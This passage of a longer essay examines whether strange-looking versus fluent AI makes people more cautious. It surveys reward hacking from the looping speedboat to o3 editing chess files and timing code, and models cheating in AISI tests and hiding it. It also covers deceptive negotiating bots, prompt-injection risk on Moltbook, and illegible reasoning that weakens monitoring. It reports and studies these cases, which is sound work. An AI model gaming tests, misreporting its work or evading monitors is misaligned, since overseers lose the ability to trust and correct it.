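Shin won the third game too, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten it without a head start more than three years earlier. At least at that magazine, KataGo was not known for its weakness.

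Trust in KataGo was still mostly reasonable. A professional who uses it to review an ordinary game will rarely meet one of the ring-shaped groups it misjudges, and a wrong answer does little harm. The same trust would be dangerous in a system that somebody had a motive to attack, and Wang and colleagues give automated financial trading as an example. The Go case shows that visible alienness was not enough to make people look for a hidden flaw. Fluency might still have made them less cautious, since nobody has tested whether players would have trusted a chatty version of KataGo more.

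### When people follow machines and when they stop

Experiments outside Go show more directly how people treat machines that are obviously machines. In a 2016 study at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Paul Robinette and colleagues had volunteers follow a guide robot to a room where they expected to answer questions about an article. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot's directions in the emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

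The volunteers relied far too much on a robot that nobody could mistake for a person. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. However, the volunteers were mostly of college age, had little time to think, and may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. The main experiment also had no human guide for comparison, so it can't show whether the robot's mechanical nature made people more or less willing to follow it.

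Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore made that comparison in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), though for much calmer decisions. They asked people to make numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then offered them advice. People relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced professional forecasters were less receptive to the algorithm's advice than laypeople, so expertise can make people resist a machine. It was harder for Go professionals to resist, because the programs had publicly beaten the best of them.

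People can also turn against algorithms quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

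This is compatible with the robot study, where a recent failure made no difference, because people in the smoky building had no time to weigh the record of the robot pointing the way. Dietvorst's participants had time to think, saw the forecasts next to the true results, and had a human alternative. KataGo's users had time too, but in ordinary games they hardly ever saw the relevant error, and no human offered better answers. People in the forecasting experiments became distrustful after seeing errors, which is different from seeing that a system is strange. KataGo's developers also responded to errors they had seen, and began training it on ring positions only after Wang and colleagues showed them games that it lost.

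## The boat that chased points, and whether language models are safer

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei from December 2016, describes a game-playing agent that was supposed to race a speedboat. Instead, it drove the boat in circles, crashing and catching fire. It took a specially trained opponent to expose KataGo's blind spot, but even a person who knows nothing about the boat game can tell that this behavior is strange. The boat is therefore a better test of visible alienness than AlphaGo's move 37, which most people found odd only after a commentator explained it.

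### Why looping beat racing

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners understand at once that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI was using the game to measure how well agents learn to race, and its researchers made the score the agent's reward because they assumed that a boat that raced well would also score well.

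The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Despite the fires, the collisions and stretches of driving the wrong way, it scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

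To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 10 points and a boat has time either to finish the course or to circle the lagoon 18 times.

| Source of points | Finishing the race | Circling the lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| Targets along the course | 50 × 10 = 500 | 6 × 10 = 60 |
| Targets in the lagoon | 0 | 18 × 3 × 10 = 540 |
| Crossing the finishing line | 0 | 0 |
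| Fires and collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 600 |

Under this scoring, reinforcement learning favours circling the lagoon. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers wanted. With these numbers, a 150-point bonus for crossing the line would solve the problem, because racing would then earn 650 points. But if the agent found a quicker way round the lagoon and could complete 24 circles, it would earn 60 + 720 = 780 points by circling, and the problem would return.

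There is a sturdier repair. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain the boat's behaviour as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to its real goal. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless it has a form that mathematicians call potential-based. For the boat, that could mean rewarding changes in its position along the course:

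reward for a step = metres completed after the step − metres completed before it

If a boat were rewarded for progress along the course, one that goes in a circle might gain 40 metres and then lose 40, so each circle would earn nothing. This reward works because a designer can define progress in a race. Nobody has a similar formula for being helpful in a conversation.

### Who became cautious

Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but they warned that developers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do. Developers therefore reward an imperfect but easily measured substitute, which sometimes leads to dangerous actions. Clark and Amodei suggested having agents imitate human players, letting people give feedback on the agent's play, or training agents on many similar games so that they learn the goal of a race. They expected problems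 with these methods too. An agent that has learned from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty might apply that lesson in a setting where doing so causes serious harm.

This caution was appropriate because the warning was about a training method that developers would go on to use for more important work. It was also reasonable to find the boat itself funny, since a burning boat in a game hurts nobody. The concern predated the boat, which gave people who were already worried a memorable example. Amodei had co-written the June 2016 paper on engineering safe AI systems, and the post refers readers to it. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalls Amodei saying "I love this boat" because "it explains the safety problem".

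AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test games released in 2017, includes a simplified version of the boat race. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had collected about 60 similar cases. One agent was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the red brick over. A simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which fooled the person judging it into thinking it had grasped the ball.

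Krakovna and colleagues concede that some of these cases may at first seem amusing and irrelevant to the real world. They place AlphaGo's move 37 on the same scale as the flipped brick because nobody expected either solution, and they write that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

It is harder to establish how far the boat worried anyone outside AI research. Government bodies now deal with reward hacking, but NIST, the US standards agency, explains it with examples of language models that altered tests or scoring code. In his speech, which was partly about policy, Clark urged the public to force AI companies to publish details about misaligned systems. By then he and Amodei, who had both publicised the boat, were building far more powerful systems at Anthropic, which they had co-founded and were helping to run.

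### An agent told to win the race

Whether the boat should worry anyone today depends on whether language models can fail in the same way. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, writing when GPT-4 was state of the art, argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language agents largely avoid such failures. By a language agent they mean a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences and repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action. The designer can therefore write "Try to win the race" instead of translating the goal into points, and a model that has learned from human text what a race is would have no reason to propose driving in circles.

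Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that people can find out what such an agent is trying to do. Researchers filled a simulated town, Smallville, with language agents, and one agent began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking for votes. Anyone could have read that goal and plan in English, whereas nobody could look up why AlphaGo chose move 37. If the two philosophers are right, people who feel more at ease with systems that use language are partly responding to a real difference, because the sentences help determine what the agent does.

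They put numbers on the benefit. They start from an earlier estimate by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, of the risk that humanity permanently loses control to AI with general abilities. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then meet situations in which they seek power (0.65), that this goes far enough to disempower humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95):

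0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third figures by ten and halve the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%

With milder reductions they get 1.9%. The sizes of the reductions are illustrative rather than measured, so the calculation shows how much would follow if their argument were sound, but it adds no evidence that the argument is sound.

The argument is incomplete because a model's behavior depends on its training as well as its instructions. "Try to win the race" describes the goal well, but the model that receives it got its habits from earlier rewards. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that human ratings can teach a model to flatter its users. They also foresaw that language agents might do worse than reinforcement learning agents at some tasks, which would give developers a reason to combine the two. Developers have since done so.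 Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that they now train coding agents largely with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a hidden set of tests. These agents take instructions in English, but they have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, as the boat did.

A more basic reply is that predicting text and playing games differ less than they seem. Prediction can be described as a game in which every word is a move and every correct guess earns a point, and a text predictor trained on records of games can play them. In both cases the network learns whatever about its surroundings helps it score, and the danger comes from the computation it ends up performing. This reply works well against the view that a system must be safe because it only predicts text. It works less well against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose case rests on what the model has learned,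 because a network trained on accounts of thousands of races has information about their purpose that the boat's agent never had.

Clark denies that there is any difference between the boat and a language model. The 2025 speech compares the boat to a model "trying to optimize for some confusing reward function" that correlates with being helpful. That correlation can fail, and the speech gives the example of a friend who sometimes announces during manic episodes that he will sell everything and start a new life. Clark tells him to go to sleep and call the next day, but a chatbot might tell the friend that he is absolutely right.

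Clark is right that developers face the same difficulty in both cases, since approval in a conversation is a substitute for helpfulness just as points were a substitute for racing. But the systems differ in what they can represent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organisation that tests AI models, points out that the boat's agent had no general knowledge of what people meant the game to be. It could not have known that it was reward hacking. Current language models can describe in some detail what their designers want, but their safety depends on whether that knowledge controls their behaviour.

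Carlsmith takes a middle position in an essay he wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares's book shortly before starting a job at Anthropic. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current AI systems, if they have any, are strange. But he thinks an AI can follow instructions safely without humanlike motives. It does need to reject opportunities to seize power in the situations it actually encounters. He compares this to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. By the same reasoning, a boat's controller would not have to care about racing as a person does, as long as it finished its races without ramming anyone.

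Carlsmith admits that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people. For less capable systems, though, his view implies that the dispute depends partly on how often and under what conditions models take the forbidden shortcut.

### What models did when told to win

In 2025 the research group Palisade told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them (Ward 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). The instruction was much like the one Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won fairly. The older o1-preview tried something similar in 36% of 123 runs. The instruction did not explicitly rule out tampering,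 but hardly anyone would take "win" to include it. However, the test left no honest way to succeed, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave on tasks they can do.

METR tested whether models would cheat when they could tell what the user wanted. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. Its program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already computed and disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. When the researchers then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. In a different task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

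These results are strong evidence against the idea that stating the goal plainly is enough. How often o3 cheated varied by task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks, and in every run on one task from another collection. In the second collection, the model could see the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea. METR notes that o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests. The behaviour was probably a habit left over from training, where similar tricks had been rewarded.

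In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a text version of the small boat race. The models saw a grid with arrows around a circuit and received points for stepping onto the arrows, but the prompt did not mention laps. A second, hidden score measured real progress. GPT-5-mini sometimes got stuck stepping onto one arrow and back off it. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, then kept doing it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another model that reasons in writing, completed its laps.

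| Model | Told to complete laps? | Visible points | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.1 | 48.4 |

The models whose boats got stuck may simply have been bad at the game, though Çağatan and Zhao treat their behavior as reward hacking. OpenAI's agent went in circles because circling earned more points than racing. In the small game, however, the model that completed its laps also earned the most visible points, so the others were failing by both measures. The prompt included only the last four steps, which may also explain their poor play. The experiment gives Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini some support, because telling the Instruct model the goal in words improved its hidden score by 31 points. It also gives Clark some support, because when the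 researchers trained smaller models by reinforcement learning in games like this one, the visible reward rose reliably, while the hidden score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

OpenAI has evidence that the same kind of training affects a leading model. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026), a Chinese account of the research, reports that one model that had to produce an odd number answered 4 because leftover data in the test implied that the grader rewarded even numbers. To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of a model, one on documents claiming that graders prefer a certain harmless feature of code, such as one way of writing a loop, and the other on documents claiming the opposite. The more the two copies then differed in their use of the feature, the more the grader's supposed preference had influenced them.

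The researchers repeated this with versions of o3 from successive stages of its reinforcement learning. The grader's supposed preference mattered more in later versions, but when the documents set users against developers, the difference stayed near zero. Training had made the model more responsive to whoever gave out the points without making it more obedient in general, which is close to what Clark claimed. These versions had not yet gone through safety training, so the result concerns what the rewards do on their own, not how the finished product behaves.

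### Whether people can read the plan

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argued that people can read a language agent's plans. In 2025 this looked fairly sound. OpenAI let METR use an automatic classifier to search o3's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. In the flagged cases that METR reviewed by hand, o3 had written about the trick in its reasoning. METR thought it fortunate that the cheating was so obvious.

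The cheating was less obvious a year later. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had to break into simulated computer systems while following set rules. It reports that all five tried to break the rules in some runs, often without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When researchers asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of these answers may reflect honest misunderstanding of the rules.

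Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, outside formal tests too, models quite commonly cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks and do not make this clear in the work they hand over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a language model inside an agent would have no incentive to mislead, partly because nobody tells it that its output drives an agent. That no longer describes the leading systems. Gui found that some coding models recognised that they were in a test environment and kept looking for the answer anyway.

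The boat's failure was obvious within seconds, but software that passes its tests looks like a success. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this can be. They gave coding agents 30 programming projects, each with a description and visible tests that checked features one at a time. They held back other tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the agents did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Honest mistakes can also produce such a gap, so it is an upper limit on how much deliberate gaming took place.

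### How often models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026)*, AISI and the safety company Gray Swan have each compared several models on one set of tasks. AISI's page gives no percentages in its text, but Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet, lists them. Gray Swan's results are from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Comparison | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
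|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rows can't be compared because their tasks and definitions of cheating differ. Within each row, the models differ too much to support a general verdict on language models. Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of Gray Swan's scenarios, far less than Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the worst model in the first row, was trained most like the boat. Its developers went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good answers. This may mean that such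 training encourages cheating, but the evidence comes from only one model.

Clark's comparison is therefore too strong if it means that language models must take such shortcuts. Some now take them rarely, at least in these tests, and developers seem to have achieved this partly by repairing the rewards, as Clark and Amodei recommended in 2016. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It attributes the drop partly to changes in how OpenAI grades answers during reinforcement learning.

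How reassuring a low rate is depends on how developers achieved it. METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It is safer to correct the scoring program so that the trick no longer earns points. Gray Swan's figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

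People also disagree about what the cheating could lead to. METR called the cases it saw in 2025 relatively benign, because they were easy to detect and mostly produced code that did not work. It worried more that rewarding such tricks in training could favour models that scheme. Faisal cites Anthropic research published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. AISI accidentally set up one task so that nobody could solve it, and a model kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert, but the attempt failed, and AISI strengthened its defences.

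Cheating by fluent systems has prompted some caution, much of it through measures that fit the problem, such as closer monitoring and better scoring programs. It has also drawn press coverage, with Constantin (2026) reporting AISI's findings within a day or so in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* nevertheless suggests that people may keep noticing such misbehaviour without ever finding it incriminating enough to become much more careful. A single instance is usually as easy to dismiss as a burning boat in a video game. The July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a security test, was much harder to dismiss.

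## Public alarm over strange machine language

In the summer of 2017, two Facebook chatbots caused much more public alarm than OpenAI's boat had, although they only bargained over imaginary books, hats and balls in bad English. Strange language is a good test of whether visible alienness makes people careful, because anyone who can read will notice it.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) showed two negotiators the same five to seven items and privately told each what the items were worth to them, 10 points in total. Each negotiator scored the value of their share, or nothing if the two recorded different deals. The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, using the value of its deal as the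 reward.

In one negotiation, a bot valued the only book at 6 points, the only hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It got the book and the hat, scoring 10, and would have scored the same if the two sides had reached this deal by typing "ball" at each other. When the researchers let both bots learn at once, each could adapt to whatever the other had begun to write, and the reward didn't depend on their using English. In one widely reprinted exchange, a bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me".

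Some of the calmer press reports described the bots' language as an efficient code. Silicon UK, for instance, wrote that the bots got points for efficiency but none for sticking with English. Silicon UK was right about English, but Lewis and colleagues describe no reward for brevity either, and the bots kept repeating "to me," which doesn't save words.

To discourage garbled messages, the researchers let only one bot learn. Its partner was a fixed copy that used only the language it had picked up from people, so an unclear message was likely to leave the learner with a worse deal. After every four rounds of reinforcement learning, the researchers also added one round of imitating the human dialogues. Their paper described both methods in June 2017, more than a month before the story caused public alarm.

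BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, dates the main wave of shutdown stories to 30 July to 1 August. One headline collected by The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) read "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". Facebook did end the garbled chats, but nobody had panicked. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, explained that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people", The Independent reported. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) was still rebutting the panic story four years later, when some social media posts presented the experiment as recent.

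The language itself may not have been what frightened people. Adrienne LaFrance had written about the bots in the Atlantic in June, and many of her readers reacted with "trepidatious wonder", according to a passage quoted by the Poetry Foundation. The bots' language was no stranger at the end of July, but by then the story included frightened engineers, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had just quarrelled in public about whether AI was dangerous. Readers who believed that Facebook's own staff had shut the bots down out of fear had a reason to worry beyond the transcripts themselves.

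The same paper reported a better reason for concern, from negotiations in plain English. In one negotiation, four books were worth nothing to the bot and two hats were worth 5 points each. The bot asked for everything except a ball. When the human refused, it gave up the worthless books as if making a concession, kept the hats and scored the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases and wrote that their bots had "learnt to deceive".

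The way the best bots chose their words partly explains why they sent misleading messages. Before each reply, a bot drafted 10 possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. A misleading message could score highest even though the people in the training data had mostly been honest. The people who bargained with the bots believed they were dealing with other people, and few seemed to realize they weren't.

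Training for results can teach a system to mislead, and keeping the bots in English did not prevent it. "Deceive" may be too strong a word for what such a small network did, and nobody lost more than a few points, but misleading behavior matters a great deal in stronger systems. In this case the strange language led the public to misjudge where the danger was, but it helped the researchers, who saw from the broken English that their reward had left something out and corrected the training.

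### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network exclusively for AI agents, went viral at the end of January 2026. The agents mostly wrote in ordinary sentences, but people found it alien that machines were apparently talking among themselves. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the "most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, where "takeoff" means the point at which humans lose control of AI progress. He noted that the agents were discussing how to speak privately. According to CTech's *The revolutionary AI social network is largely humans operating fleets of bots*, the uproar centred on "unsettling conversations" of this kind.

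Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a simple web request. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who investigated the site, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If those accounts were still in the total, they made up about two thirds of the registered agents.

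Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". This is probably right about who controlled the accounts, but it doesn't settle who thought of the posts. An owner might dictate a post word for word, suggest a topic, or leave the agent to itself, and the ownership figures would be the same in each case. Even a post that no person had prompted would be weak evidence of a plot. Language models have learned from a great deal of science fiction, so a model posting on a forum for AIs may well write what AIs say on such forums in stories.

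Moltbook's real security problem was a much more ordinary one, a database without the rules that should have restricted access. The site's founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he had written none of its code and had left that to AI. Wiz found the way in within minutes. Anyone on the internet could read 35,000 email addresses and take over any agent's account. People had feared secret conversations between the agents, but outsiders could read the agents' private messages too, some of which contained passwords for other companies' AI services.

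Outsiders could also rewrite posts. This is worse on a site for agents than on one for people, because a language model may follow instructions it finds in the text it reads. An attacker could hide a command in a popular post, and an agent with access to its owner's files might carry it out. Some security experts warned against running OpenClaw, a program for creating such agents, on any device that held sensitive data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* likewise focused on impersonation and malicious instructions, not on what the agents said to one another.

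This caution addressed real risks, and some of it led to quick action. Moltbook fixed the last security hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* adds that the site temporarily went offline and reset every agent's access key. But these repairs protected only Moltbook accounts and did not stop agents elsewhere from obeying instructions hidden in what they read.

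Moltbook's strangeness did some good indirectly. It made the site go viral, which drew the attention of Wiz, whose researchers tested the site and found the open database. The strange posts contained no clue to this mistake, which was of a kind Wiz had already found in other applications built largely by AI. Charlie Eriksen, another security researcher, told Fortune that the episode was "a wake-up call in many ways". It may have been for security specialists, but readers who came away worried about machines plotting in private had learned little about protecting their passwords.

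### Garbled written reasoning

Much stranger language has appeared in written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. OpenAI's o3, which cheated in many of METR's tests in 2025, was apparently considering how people would check its work when it wrote, "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade." The pseudonymous forum writer 1a3orn (2025) collected such passages in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* and listed six possible causes, which may overlap.

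The most alarming explanation for the strange language is that the model writes in code to hide its thoughts. If so, it should do this most when it has something to hide. 1a3orn compared how often o3 used the word "marinade" with how often it occurs in normal human text. In tests of the model's honesty and obedience, where somebody was likely to be watching, the word was 6,943 times as common as normal. In a set of science puzzles, it was 8,344 times as common. The model could be using odd words in the puzzles too so that they don't stand out elsewhere, but that seems far-fetched for a model that wrote openly about cheating in METR's tests.

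A code could also be innocent if it only let the model think in fewer words. o3's use of "watchers" for people who might read its reasoning hints at this, and is a slight stretch of the English word that is easy to follow. But repeating "illusions" does not seem to save words, and neither did "to me to me". *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* reports a small experiment that counts against this explanation, though it presents the write-up as "quick thoughts".

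1a3orn's second explanation is that the odd words are a by-product of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Training reinforces everything a model wrote in a successful attempt, including the parts that did not help. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 of 100 attempts and, by chance, writes "marinade" in 6 of the 30 successes and 7 of the 70 failures. The word did not help, but it appears in 20% of the successes and only 10% of the failures, so training makes it more likely. Over a large number of attempts such accidents should mostly cancel out, but some may become established before they do. A commenter quotes Meta's report on one of its models, according to which gibberish can increase "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced".

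Deleting the odd words would help to decide between these explanations. The model's answers should get much worse without them if they are a working code, but hardly change if they are a by-product. In a related case, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model during training for keeping to one language in its reasoning, and performance fell slightly. This suggests that mixing languages helped the model slightly, but R1's mixture of Chinese and English differs from o3's "illusions".

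Gibberish may sometimes come from how a model is being run rather than from its training. A 2025 paper by a researcher who writes as Jozdien found that R1's reasoning was often illegible. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code and questions but ran the model on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and none of the new reasoning was gibberish. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%, so the original server had probably been running a damaged version of the model. Jozdien largely conceded the point. But nostalgebraist thinks that o3's oddities are real, and says its reasoning typically starts out strange but readable and soon ends up in "vantage parted illusions land".

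On this evidence, o3 was probably not hiding anything on purpose, and its most repetitive passages were most likely an accident of training. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 produced illegible reasoning in a few kinds of training task, but with "little sign of deceptive or highly surprising actions" (quoted in Belshaw, *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*).

### Why harmless gibberish still matters

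Unreadable reasoning can still be unsafe when its cause is innocent, because a monitor that can't follow a passage can't tell whether it contains a plan or only noise. Written reasoning is one of the few places where people can catch a model planning something it shouldn't do. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, points out that both humans and weaker, more trusted models can read such reasoning. This makes it practical to check far more text than a human team could read. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore argue that developers should assess reasoning models partly by how well weaker models can follow them.

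Eadicicco (2026) reports in a CNN article, *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, that METR read about 1,300 transcripts of raw reasoning when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, told her what an investigator might find if models stopped reasoning in English: "it'll all just be numbers everywhere". Losing the ability to read those transcripts would be serious, whether or not any model had intended it.

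For about a year, o3's gibberish got little attention outside the field. Facebook's bots had made headlines around the world within weeks, although they could only divide up items such as hats. One reason is that hardly anybody saw o3's gibberish. OpenAI shows users a summary of the reasoning, so people who used o3 every day read fluent text, while the strange passages circulated in technical papers and on forums.

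The issue drew wider attention in September 2026, more because of a new model than because of the earlier gibberish. The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a design that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The worry was about "neuralese", reasoning that a model passes from one step to the next as numbers instead of words. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

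The secret-language headline also returned that month. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) described a study by the start-up Emergence, in which agents running on several companies' models developed shorthand and gave words new meanings. Up to half of their messages became unintelligible to people. As in 2017, "secret" suggested an intention to hide, and shorthand is not evidence of one. But this time the headline was close to a real problem, because companies now give such agents real work and people need to be able to check it.

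The press also supported a sound concern with some poor evidence. Wccftech's *In About A Year, We Might Lose The Ability To Detect* warned that leading models might soon be able to scheme unnoticed, and illustrated this with R1's garbled reasoning about a chemistry problem. But nostalgebraist traced R1's gibberish largely to a badly configured server.

When a model's reasoning is gibberish, overseers can at least tell that they can't read it. Developers could remove the gibberish by rewarding reasoning that looks like good English, much as Facebook's researchers kept their bots to human language. Jozdien warns that a model trained this way might learn to write more legible text that reveals no more about how it reached its answer. Overseers would then lose the warning that gibberish gave them, and a monitor reading the legible text might be falsely reassured.

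OpenAI's tests of Astra point to a similar danger. Its monitors were less likely to catch misbehaviour by reading Astra's reasoning than they had been with older models. Astra could do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it had more control over what it did write. OpenAI wrote that it would lose confidence in its current detection methods if the trend continued, and in October it said it was putting "significant resources" into monitoring. However, written reasoning takes time and money, so companies also have a motive to let their models skip it, and nobody can notice strange language in steps that a model doesn't write out.

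## ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4: fluency as a cause of concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a polite chatbot that anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. If fluent language mainly reassured people, that share should have fallen.

Fluency may well have caused the alarm. Anyone who can read can judge a chatbot's answers, whereas most people could not judge AlphaGo's moves. Alan Turing chose conversation as his test of machine intelligence, and many people share his intuition that a machine that talks well must be thinking. A fluent machine can also deceive and impersonate people, which a Go program cannot do.

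A South Korean newspaper column from June 2023, Asia Business Daily's *Between AlphaGo and ChatGPT*, makes a similar comparison. AlphaGo was amazing but seemed to exist "at a distance", whereas ChatGPT had "quietly stepped into our lives". The columnist asked ChatGPT whether South Korea had prepared properly for AI since the AlphaGo match, passed on its favourable answer, and concluded that the country should become more competitive, without asking for more caution. ChatGPT's closeness made AI seem urgent, but the columnist's response was much like the government's after the "AlphaGo shock".

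### When Americans became more worried

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked adults six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It last asked in the month before the July 2026 intrusion.

| Dates of survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
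|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question began by explaining that AI programs learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, so December 2022, when ChatGPT was two weeks old, is the better starting point. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small movements since 2023 may be noise. The 14-point jump in 2023 is far too large to be noise.

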